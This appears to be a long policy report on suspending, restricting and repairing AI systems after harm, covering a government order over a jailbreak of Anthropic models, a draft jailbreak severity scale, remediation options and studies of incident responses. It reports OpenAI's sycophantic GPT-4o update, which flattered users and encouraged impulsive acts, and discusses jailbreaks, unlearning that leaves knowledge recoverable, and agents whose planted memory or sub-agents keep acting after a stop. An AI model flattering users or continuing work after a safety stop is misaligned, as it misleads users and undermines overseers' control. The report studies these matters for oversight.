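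An emergency may leave little time for notice, and ninety minutes is probably enough to switch off a model, but a company can't respond to an accusation without being told what it is. Amazon had already shared its report with Anthropic, so Anthropic could guess that the order was about that report, but it could not know whether officials had found anything else. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the government's concern and a chance to fix the problem. Sending a warning with the evidence would have carried little risk, because Anthropic already had the report and the government could still have ordered a suspension that evening.

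Lutnick gave few reasons. He cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. If publishing detailed reasons would teach attackers the jailbreak, the government could give the details to the company in confidence and publish a summary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests what such a summary might cover: the nature of the threat, what would resolve it, and whether other models are likely to face the same restrictions.

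A proportionate order restricts no more than the danger requires. This order restricted access by nationality, although the fault concerned a kind of request. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a hospital's security team in an allied country could not. Rozenshtein adds that such controls might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

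A narrower order could have told Anthropic to send all requests about software security to an older model while its engineers worked on a repair. Everyone who used Fable 5 for other work would have kept it. Anthropic could have offered this arrangement itself, though it is unclear whether that would have satisfied the government. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued its order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Even a narrow restriction hinders some legitimate work. Anthropic concedes that its new classifier wrongly flags more requests during routine programming, and Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

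An appeal is useful only if it is quick. The Commerce Department can impose this kind of order by private letter, without public consultation, and Kessler said that it had not needed a review by other agencies. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion had a serious argument, since Harvard Law Review's essay doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an "export" when the user never receives the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal basis plausible but thinks this point is far from clear. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court little to decide. A judge or a panel with security clearance should be able to examine the evidence for an emergency order within days.

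Finally, the order had no time limit. When Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return in part, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The models were offline for about 18 days. In the worked example, users lose 90 from a full suspension of that length. If two days of testing had shown that there was no fault, 80 of that loss would have been unnecessary.

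A better rule would let an authority suspend a system for perhaps three days on a credible report of serious danger. To extend the order, the authority would have to show an independent reviewer the results of its own tests. Each further extension should require stronger evidence, because the authority has had more time to collect it. This rule adds some paperwork for the authority when the danger is real, but it lets people use the system again when it isn't.

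The power Lutnick used is still available. Kessler told Congress that he expects more rules on releasing frontier models, but also that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". The executive order in force at the time only asked developers to share models with the government voluntarily. Without a published standard, a developer can best protect itself by staying on good terms with officials, which does little to make the model safe.

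### The proposed severity scale

Much of the June dispute was about how bad one jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure it. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
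| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
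| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher has kept it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Assessors can raise the level the total gives but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if engineers have no quick way to block the technique.

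The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The level is supposed to determine the developer's response. So far, Anthropic has described that response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It would begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The draft does not propose a level at which a government should suspend a model.

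If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic would have scored Amazon's finding as CJS-0, since its retests showed no capability gain. Officials who believed that the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon would have scored it far higher. The scale wouldn't have settled the disagreement, but it would have reduced much of it to whether other available models can do the same thing, which engineers can test in a day or two. Somebody other than the developer would have to run that test, because a company that wants to keep selling its model has a strong incentive to report a zero. The rule against lowering a level does not help if the company's first score is too low.

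Measuring against other models has another weakness. If three companies release models with the same dangerous ability, each can point to the other two and score its own jailbreak as adding no danger. That is reasonable when an authority can restrict only one of them, because attackers would switch to another. But an authority that can restrict all three should measure the danger against a world in which none of them offers the ability.

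The scale also measures only part of what a decision requires. In the worked example, the scale would help estimate the harm of 100 a day, but it wouldn't show whether the report is true or what losses a suspension would cause.

### Could a similar scale cover other harms?

Two of the four criteria, ease of weaponization and discoverability, make little sense for psychological harm. Someone has to look for a jailbreak and then use it, but a chatbot can encourage a distressed person's delusions without anyone trying to make it do so. A scale for psychological harm would instead need to measure how often ordinary conversations lead to a harmful answer and how vulnerable the people in them are.

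Testers can measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, though they cannot ethically reproduce the injury itself. Suppose they simulate 10,000 conversations with users in crisis, and clinicians judge that 20 of the answers encourage self-harm. At that rate, a chatbot that has 500,000 such conversations a week would give about 1,000 harmful answers in that time. An authority could act on that figure without proving that any particular answer caused an injury.

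This evidence is weaker than a jailbreak test, because simulated users may not behave like real ones and some harm builds up over months of conversation. It would still justify a narrow measure, such as ending these conversations and directing people to a helpline. Shutting down the whole chatbot would require much stronger evidence, particularly if it also helps some people in distress.

The first criterion would be seriously misleading for discrimination. A hiring program exactly as biased as the recruiters it replaced would score zero for capability gain, and the scoring would stop there. But an employer may not discriminate merely because its recruiters did so before. A better scale would measure what people lose, how many are affected, how much the error rate differs between groups, and whether the operator can repair the harm afterwards. A wrongly refused rent subsidy would score high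 for what people lose, because paying the full arrears later does not help a tenant whom the landlord has already evicted.

Such a scale would also need evidence about groups, which a single complaint rarely provides. The cleaner's complaint gave the city good reason to recheck other refusals, but hardly enough reason to suspend them all. Once the recheck showed a pattern among people paid weekly, the city was clearly justified in sending refusals to caseworkers. At 20 minutes a file, ten caseworkers could recheck 200 refusals in about a day.

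## Can a system be restricted or repaired without shutting it down?

An operator that can restrict a system narrowly can act without waiting for strong evidence. Most operators have several ways to impose such restrictions, which differ in how fast they work and how much else they break.

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It looks up doses in a database, but about one time in 20 it tells the parent of a small child to give twice the right dose of paracetamol. The chain and its supplier could respond in seven ways, listed roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are estimates for an operator that has prepared.

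| Measure | Typical time | What it can break | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a feature or tool | Minutes | Every task that relies on it | Try the task on each version of the product |
| Limit users or request rates | Minutes | Service for heavy but legitimate users | See whether blocked users can return with new accounts |
| Add a filter | Hours for a simple rule; days or weeks for a trained classifier | Harmless requests that look similar | Try reworded versions of the failure and a sample of ordinary requests |
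| Change the system prompt | Hours | Unrelated answers | Repeat the failing question many times |
| Roll back | Hours to a day | Improvements made since the old version | Rerun the failure, and the cases that the newer version had fixed |
| Retrain | Days to months | Abilities that nobody meant to change | Run the full set of release tests |
| Remove learned information | Weeks or longer | Related knowledge | Try to bring the information back |

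### Quick restrictions

Engineers can usually disable a tool by changing a setting. But if the chain only disconnects the dose database, the chatbot may answer from memory, which could be worse. The chain has to switch off dosing answers altogether and send parents to a pharmacist. It should then test the change by asking the chatbot for a dose on the website, in the app and anywhere else it runs. After X restricted Grok's image editing, testers could still get sexualised images from Grok's own app.

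Limits on users and request rates work well against abuse but badly against ordinary mistakes. If 2,000 parents a day ask about doses, the chatbot gives about 100 wrong answers, and halving the requests still leaves about 50. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a developer can identify its own paying customers more easily than the people who use those customers' products. If one person abuses the pharmacy's chatbot, the company that supplies the model may see only the pharmacy's account, and blocking that account would cut off every parent.

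A developer can also reduce the amount of text the model processes at once, or start a new session after a set number of messages. These measures may help with faults that build up over a long conversation, such as a chatbot gradually going along with someone's delusion. They are a nuisance for a user editing a long contract, because the model can no longer process the beginning along with the rest.

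A filter blocks requests or answers that match a description. In an hour, the pharmacy could write a rule that blocks any answer mentioning a child and a number of millilitres. That rule would miss "two big spoonfuls" and would block harmless advice about how much water a child should drink. A trained classifier handles varied wording better but takes longer to build; Anthropic had one ready for Fable 5 within three weeks of the government's order. Tests of a filter should use rewordings that its developers haven't seen, and count both the harmless requests it blocks and the harmful ones it misses.

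The system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. The pharmacy could add an instruction never to give doses for children, without retraining the model. But models do not follow instructions every time, and the chatbot might start refusing to answer adults' questions too. One safe answer is little evidence that the fix worked, since the faulty chatbot was already right 19 times out of 20. Sixty safe answers in 60 tries at the failing question would be much better evidence, because a chatbot with the old fault would do that less than 5% of the time.

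### Rolling back and retraining

To roll back a system, engineers have to restore the old prompt, filters and tool connections along with the old model. If the pharmacy's database has switched from millilitres to milligrams since the previous version, the old chatbot might read 120 milligrams (about a teaspoon of children's syrup) as 120 millilitres, which would be a far worse error than the one the rollback was meant to fix. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may have to withdraw several earlier versions if it cannot tell whether they share the fault.

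Retraining changes the model itself. Engineers typically show it examples of good answers, then have it write many of its own, score them, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This can fix faults that are hard to describe in a filter, such as an ingratiating tone. But the adjustments can affect answers on any subject, so a model retrained to be more careful about children's doses may also become vague about adults'. O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human ratings steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

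### Releasing a change in stages

Any repair can introduce a new fault, so many operators first give the new version to a small share of users. Jönsson and colleagues recommend setting, in advance, the thresholds a system must meet at each stage before the next one begins. They treat those thresholds as provisional, because an operator can confirm that a system is useful only once people rely on it in real work.

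Suppose a chatbot has 10 million sessions a day, and a new version has a fault that harms someone in one session out of every 10,000, at random. The chance that the fault never appears in a trial of *n* sessions is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Share of one day's sessions | Sessions | Expected failures | Chance that the fault never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 0.5 | About 61% |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 5 | Under 1% |
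| 5% | 500,000 | 50 | Almost zero |
| 100% | 10 million | 1,000 | Almost zero |

An operator that stops its trial after 5,000 sessions will probably see nothing wrong, release the version to everyone and harm about 1,000 people a day. A trial of 50,000 sessions will almost certainly include the failure, though it will harm about five people.

Somebody also has to notice the failure and report it. If users report only one failure in ten, the operator hears of one for every 100,000 sessions, and the chance that a trial of 50,000 sessions produces no report goes back up to 61%.

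A larger trial does not help if it lacks the conditions that cause the fault. The rent-subsidy company could have tested a million applications on February's records without finding its error, because that February had only four Fridays. A larger trial also does not help if the operator measures the wrong thing, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI in April 2025.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

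OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release an overly agreeable update of GPT-4o. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, and so did the memory feature in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement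 from a few days earlier, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Most of the evidence before release was favourable. The model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

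OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but users liked it, and OpenAI released it, which it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly on ratings, so flattery could raise its score in both training and testing.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and OpenAI's own data had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt as a partial measure while it prepared a full rollback. The change quickly reduced much of the harm. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Users got the previous version back before the company fully understood what had gone wrong.

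OpenAI said it would now treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad "personality" as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

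Willison (2025), in a blog post named after OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of an outage. The account is unusually frank about a decision the company got wrong. But outsiders still can't easily check the promise that testers' unease can stop a release, because they rarely hear about the warnings a company overrules.

### The leak in Cloudflare's AI service

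Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs AI models on its own servers for customers. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, answers from one of these models, GLM-5.3, sometimes contained text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch between two settings, which triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the model.

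While a model reads a prompt, it saves intermediate results in memory called the KV cache. Requests from different customers share this memory, and Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* explains that running more requests on the same hardware lets the company serve more people at lower cost. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), programs like SGLang usually leave old data in memory until new data overwrites it, because erasing it after each request would slow them down.

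Cloudflare accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, or word fragments, but the machines that read the prompts had memory for only 681,280. The company knew this before launch and expected SGLang to reject anything longer. SGLang marked such prompts as rejected and replaced each one with a single-token placeholder, but kept processing the request. The machines reading the prompt filled only one page of memory, but the machines writing the answer then read every page reserved for the request, and the other pages still held other people's data. The customer received a fluent answer with no error message.

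Cloudflare had tested whether the model responded and how fast, but not whether its answers made sense. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, but described it only as a cause of garbled output.

According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), an outside security researcher, Gadi Evron, reported the leak late on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and closed the model to customers at 14:00 UTC. It corrected the setting, installed a patched version of SGLang and reopened the model at 19:40. The memory now holds about twice the longest permitted prompt, and SGLang rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. Cloudflare also now compares the two settings before each launch.

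The leak affected 155 answers, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. With hindsight, Cloudflare could have capped prompts at that length and kept the model running for nearly everyone. KIberblick recommends the same cap to other operators whose memory is too small. But a cap is safe only if engineers are sure that length is the cause. When they aren't sure and private data is leaking, shutting down one model for an afternoon seems the right choice, especially since the fault affected none of Cloudflare's other models.

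Cloudflare did less well at informing people. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), which reproduces the notice from that day, lists a minor incident with "increased errors" and does not mention leaked data. The full account appeared almost seven weeks later, as did one from the SGLang team. There was a case for delaying the technical details, because other companies were running the same faulty program and the fixes came out only in October. But Cloudflare could have warned the affected customers privately, and it does not say in its public account whether it did.

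The SGLang team used the time to look for similar faults and, KIberblick reports, found a group of them. For example, if a customer's request is cancelled while data is still moving between machines, the late data can end up in another request's memory. Standard settings had allowed this since early 2025. SGLang now has a check that can detect such mix-ups, but it is off by default because it slows the program down.

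### Can a model unlearn something?

Sometimes the problem is what a model has learned, such as someone's home address or how to make a pathogen. The surest way to remove it is to train a new model without the relevant data, which for a large model can take months and cost many millions of dollars. In machine unlearning, a cheaper alternative, engineers adjust the existing model until it does badly on the unwanted material but still does well on everything else.

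After unlearning, it is hard to tell whether a model has lost the information or merely stopped producing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this by applying unlearning to a set of facts, retraining the model on some of them, and asking it about the rest. The remaining facts could not be guessed from the retrained ones, so a model that had lost them should have failed. The retrained models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

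Companies often store a model's weights with less precision to save memory, which can also accidentally restore information removed by unlearning. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that are also meant to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, but 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed it.

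Leaving dangerous information out of the training data works better than adding safeguards later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with about 7 billion weights. The models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. However, they could still use the dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt, and the method can't be applied to a model that is already in use.

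Unlearning may therefore be good enough for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, where users cannot retrain the model or round its weights. The developer should still try to recover the information before relying on unlearning, and should check that the chatbot doesn't look up the address online. Unlearning is much less suitable for a model that anyone can download, or for complying with a regulator's deletion order. Destroying the whole model is crude, but it removes the information, provided nobody has kept a copy.

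### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Stopping an agent, unlike stopping a chatbot, may leave a job half done. Suppose a company uses an agent to move 300 employees to a new payroll system, and the agent closes the old records in batches before it opens new ones. The company notices a fault and stops the agent after it has closed 180 old records and opened 150 new ones, so 30 people are in neither system and will miss their pay. If the company restarts the agent from the beginning, the agent may create duplicate records for the 150 people it has already moved, and the company may pay them twice.

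The company could have reduced this risk by making the agent finish processing each employee before starting the next, so that a stop would leave at most one person's changes incomplete. It could also have given every action a unique number so that the payroll system would ignore repeats. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reliably undone, and it makes sense to require a person's approval for those if a mistake would be serious.

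Switching off the model may not be enough. Pan and colleagues note that what a persistent agent does next depends on its saved task list, permissions and login credentials, and on the effects it has already had elsewhere. If an attacker has planted a false instruction in the agent's memory, rolling back the model won't remove it. The operator has to revoke the agent's credentials and inspect its memory before restarting it. Pan and colleagues would also give an agent no more authority than an untrusted account.

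Some systems also improve themselves by turning experience into lasting changes. Pan and colleagues want operators to treat each change as a repair, with its own version number and new tests. Otherwise, an operator that wants to undo a change may have no earlier version to restore.

Agents that hand parts of a task to sub-agents raise another difficulty. A Cloudflare changelog describes a feature for such agents. When the main agent recovers from an interruption, it reconnects to its sub-agents' results instead of running them again. This saves hours of work after a crash, but after a safety stop, a sub-agent that keeps working could continue the harm. An operator should therefore rehearse a stop on a realistic task and check that activity has stopped in every account the agents can use.

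### Products that depend on the model

A restriction can also break other companies' products. In *GLM 5.2 premature end of chat*, a thread on the support forum for the programming tool Cursor, a user reported that a model was cutting off its answers and that Cursor had become unusable. A support worker reproduced the fault but could not say when it would be fixed, and suggested switching to an Anthropic or OpenAI model.

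That was easy because Cursor offers several companies' models. It would be much harder for a firm that has spent a year adjusting its prompts and tests to one model. Suppose the firm's software turns doctors' notes into forms, and the replacement model writes dates in a different order. The software might reject every form or, worse, read 3 April as 4 March. Customers who need a fallback should try it on real work every few months.

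Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model so that updates don't surprise them. This slows repairs, because faults in the old version keep affecting customers until they move to the new one. For serious faults, the developer should be able to set a deadline for moving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a record of what customers use a model for, so that the developer can first contact those in safety-critical work, such as companies that run mental health apps.

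### People who are attached to the model

Users can depend on a model emotionally too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

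OpenAI was replacing an older product, but withdrawing a model for safety reasons would affect these users in the same way. The warmth people missed is also hard to separate from the fault OpenAI had tried to fix in April 2025. People who rely on an overly agreeable chatbot may be both the most harmed by it and the most distressed to lose it.

If the danger is immediate, the developer should restrict the dangerous conversations at once, for instance by directing people in crisis to a helpline. It can then retire the model over several weeks, with clear notice and a way for users to save their conversations, because a sudden shutdown could leave the most vulnerable users without support. Without the restrictions, those users would remain exposed to the danger during those weeks.

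### Weights that people have downloaded

None of these measures works reliably once people have downloaded a model's weights. The developer can delete the download page and publish a safer version, but the old copies still work, and their owners can remove filters, change the system prompt or retrain the model. A regulator can order a recall, but nobody has a complete list of the copies.

Companies that host open models can still act for their own customers. GLM-5.3's weights are public, yet Cloudflare could close access to the model on its own servers within hours. Other operators had to fix the program SGLang themselves, and KIberblick warns that its older branches will not get the repairs. Fixes for faulty open models also depend on each operator installing them, and an operator who uses a model to write malware will not want to.

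Open weights protect people who depend on a model, because the developer cannot take it away or change it suddenly. But the developer gives up most of its chances to correct mistakes, so the safeguards have to work before release. Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that might last. A cautious developer could first offer the model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if no serious fault appears.

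### When to restore service

Before a repaired system returns to full use, the operator should identify the cause, test the repair on the original failure and on ordinary cases, and arrange to monitor the system more closely for a time. OpenAI could bring back the earlier GPT-4o without a full explanation because it already knew how that version behaved. A new version has no such record, and engineers who don't know the cause may stop the visible failure without fixing the underlying problem. For example, the rent-subsidy company could have got the cleaner approved by lowering the cut-off score, but it would then have approved many people who earn too much.

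O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic harm, and would consider retiring it permanently if engineers cannot find a robust repair. For less dangerous systems, an operator can restore service in stages and keep the fallback ready in case the fault returns.

The period of closer monitoring should depend on how often the fault used to appear. If it appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the operator needs about 30,000 sessions without a failure to be reasonably confident that the repair worked, because an unrepaired system would get that far only 5% of the time. The sessions also have to include the conditions that caused the fault. After the repair, the city's staff reviewed every automatic refusal for two months, but both months could easily have had only four Fridays. They should continue until they have checked a month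 with five.

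## What usually happens after an AI system causes harm?

If everything goes well in the rent-subsidy example, the city stops the automatic refusals, the company repairs its software and the cleaner gets her arrears. Several research groups have used public collections of AI incidents to study what happens in real cases. These collections cover only what companies, courts and regulators did in public.

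### Statements are common and payments are rare

In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues studied 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of AI controversies. They read 200 of the incidents closely and identified ten kinds of response. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to mark which responses had occurred in each incident, based on its summary and linked articles. An incident can have more than one kind of response.

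| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | A statement by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | An investigation (34%), a lawsuit (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines and other penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal of content or a product recall (11%), a design change (11%), a new law or policy (7%), discontinuation of a product or feature (4%) |

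Some of these labels make the responses sound better than they were. "Acknowledgement" includes denials, such as when Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. "Remedy" consists mostly of penalties, and the people harmed received compensation in only 65 of the 1,060 incidents.

The figures for rare responses are also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues checked the model against human coders on 20 incidents for each kind of response. It was right 87% of the time overall and in 17 of the 20 cases for discontinuation. If it wrongly marked just 2% of the roughly 1,010 incidents without a discontinuation as having one, about 20 of the 47 discontinuations it found would be mistakes. It may also have missed some real ones. The 4% figure is good evidence that public reports seldom mention a permanent withdrawal, but it isn't a precise rate.

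Companies seldom explain in public what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors had started to tag official responses from developers and deployers. Only 48 incidents had any tagged response. The researchers read the tagged reports and found that 97% were something else, such as a victim's reaction or a comment a journalist had requested. The few real responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay and a security company's report on a robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

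Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get a better response than individual users. Microsoft answered the Tay scandal with a blog post, but when its AI harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month. The two cases are years apart, so Microsoft may have changed its practice in the meantime.

### Reported, carried out, effective

The largest of these studies is *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues. It uses one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three repositories. A language model listed the responses in each article and sorted them into categories. It found and classified responses in 6,893 entries.

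The classification builds on an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks, compiled from published frameworks. That list mostly covers what an organisation can plan for itself, so the classification adds four categories for what happens after an incident. The ranges below show how the share of classified entries varied between repositories.

- **Corrective and restrictive actions (19.5–25.2%)** include disabling a feature, withdrawing a system or pausing its use in one country.
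- **Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions (33.5–44.6%)** include lawsuits, investigations, orders and fines.
- **Financial, economic and market controls (12.6–15.8%)** include compensation, settlements and removal from an app store.
- **Avoidance and denial (3.3–4.4%)** covers companies that reject responsibility, refuse to act or conceal a known harm.

Popchanovska and colleagues separate denial from the other categories because it can delay a correction. Denial's true share is probably higher, since journalists rarely have anything to report when a company stays silent. Legal action is probably over-represented because lawsuits are public and engineering repairs usually aren't.

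A reported response may never have happened, because journalists often describe a company's plans in the same way as its actions. The model gave both the same label. For instance, the technology news site CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, after readers found errors in them. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again, so a count based only on the January news would include a withdrawal that may have lasted just a few weeks.

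The labels can miss a restriction or record one that applied to a different system. CNET's parent company paused the AI articles for a time, but neither of the two CNET entries received the label for restrictions. An entry about ChatGPT falsely saying that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons did receive it, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news-summary tool.

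Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label 300 entries. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. This suggests the model's labels are about as consistent as a person's, but the model and both people used only the category names, without the definitions. Even if every label were right, the labels would not show that the response had worked.

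### Why one study finds 4% and another 57.5%

Mumtaz and colleagues report that 57.5% of their 480 incidents involved a recall, suspension or removal of the system. That is 13 times the share of discontinuations that Xiao and colleagues found. Mumtaz and colleagues' figures on detection have problems.

| Study | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 AIAAIC incidents | Permanent or long-term discontinuation | 4.4% |
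| Xiao and colleagues | The same incidents | Removal of content or a product recall | 11.4% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 entries with a reported response | Any restriction on a system or its use, including an announced one | 19.5–25.2% |
| Mumtaz and colleagues | 480 selected incidents from the AI Incident Database | Words about recall, suspension or shutdown | 57.5% |

The gap is partly due to different definitions. Mumtaz and colleagues count a chatbot that goes offline for a week as a suspension, but Xiao and colleagues don't count it as a discontinuation. However, adding every removal and recall to the discontinuations would bring Xiao and colleagues' figure to 16% at most, and some of those cases involved deleting a fake video rather than restricting a system.

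The choice of incidents probably explains more. Mumtaz and colleagues kept only 480 of 1,365 incidents, leaving out scams and some other cases. When an anonymous scammer clones someone's voice, often no identifiable operator can withdraw the system, so excluding such cases raises the withdrawal rate. They found withdrawals in 57.5% of their sample, or 276 incidents. If none of the 885 incidents they dropped had led to a withdrawal, the rate for the whole database would be 20%, about what Popchanovska and colleagues found for restrictions. But some of the dropped incidents certainly did. For example, the database includes Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016, but that incident is too old for their sample.

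Searching for keywords could also inflate the figure. An article may contain "suspended" because a school suspended a pupil, or "shut down" because campaigners demanded a shutdown that never happened. The AI Incident Database holds about five articles per incident, which gives a search several chances to find such a word. If, hypothetically, 15% of articles contained one for an unrelated reason, independently of each other, the search would flag 56% of incidents with five articles even if nobody had withdrawn a system. The real error rate is unknown because Mumtaz and colleagues did not check their coding against expert judgement.

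The figure of about a fifth to a quarter is the most believable of these for restrictions in general, because the model interpreted each article instead of matching words. It still leaves out entries with no reported response. None of the figures shows how often operators withdraw harmful systems, because the repositories miss most incidents that never reach the news. The figures also don't show whether a withdrawal was the right choice, since a narrower restriction might have been better.

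### Why organisations abandon algorithms

An earlier study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), is more useful for understanding how organisations come to withdraw AI systems. It traced 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the 60% success rate is not typical of all campaigns.

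Most of the organisations stopped using their systems voluntarily, often under public pressure. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story, Oregon's human services department decided to end a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, on which it had spent four years. Court cases took years. In Idaho, the lawyers who challenged the state's care-budget formula spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

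Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned sooner than systems that judge people who may not know about them. A stand-alone chatbot was also easier to abandon than software on which other work depended. After a court ruled against the Arkansas home-care algorithm, for example, officials had to rush to train human assessors. Both findings are bad news for someone like the cleaner, because she never sees the system that judges her and the city relies on it for thousands of decisions.

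Companies were less likely to fix a problem or abandon a system when they dealt with their critics in private. Users had complained that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, but the company responded only after one complaint went viral, and then it invited the person who made it to a call. A complaint procedure that settles every case confidentially could have the same effect.

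When organisations abandoned a system, they usually left its past decisions in place and rarely compensated the people it had harmed. Employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and Oregon did not reopen closed investigations. Britain's exam boards were an exception. After students protested, they replaced every grade that an algorithm had set. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing from that settlement. By contrast, the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud.

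The product can also survive losing a customer. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica. The company had contracts with dozens of other American cities, and another police-technology company later bought some of its intellectual property.

### Do corrections stop the harm from coming back?

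No study seems to have followed a large group of AI incidents to see whether the repairs lasted. The best evidence comes from individual systems that outsiders retested.

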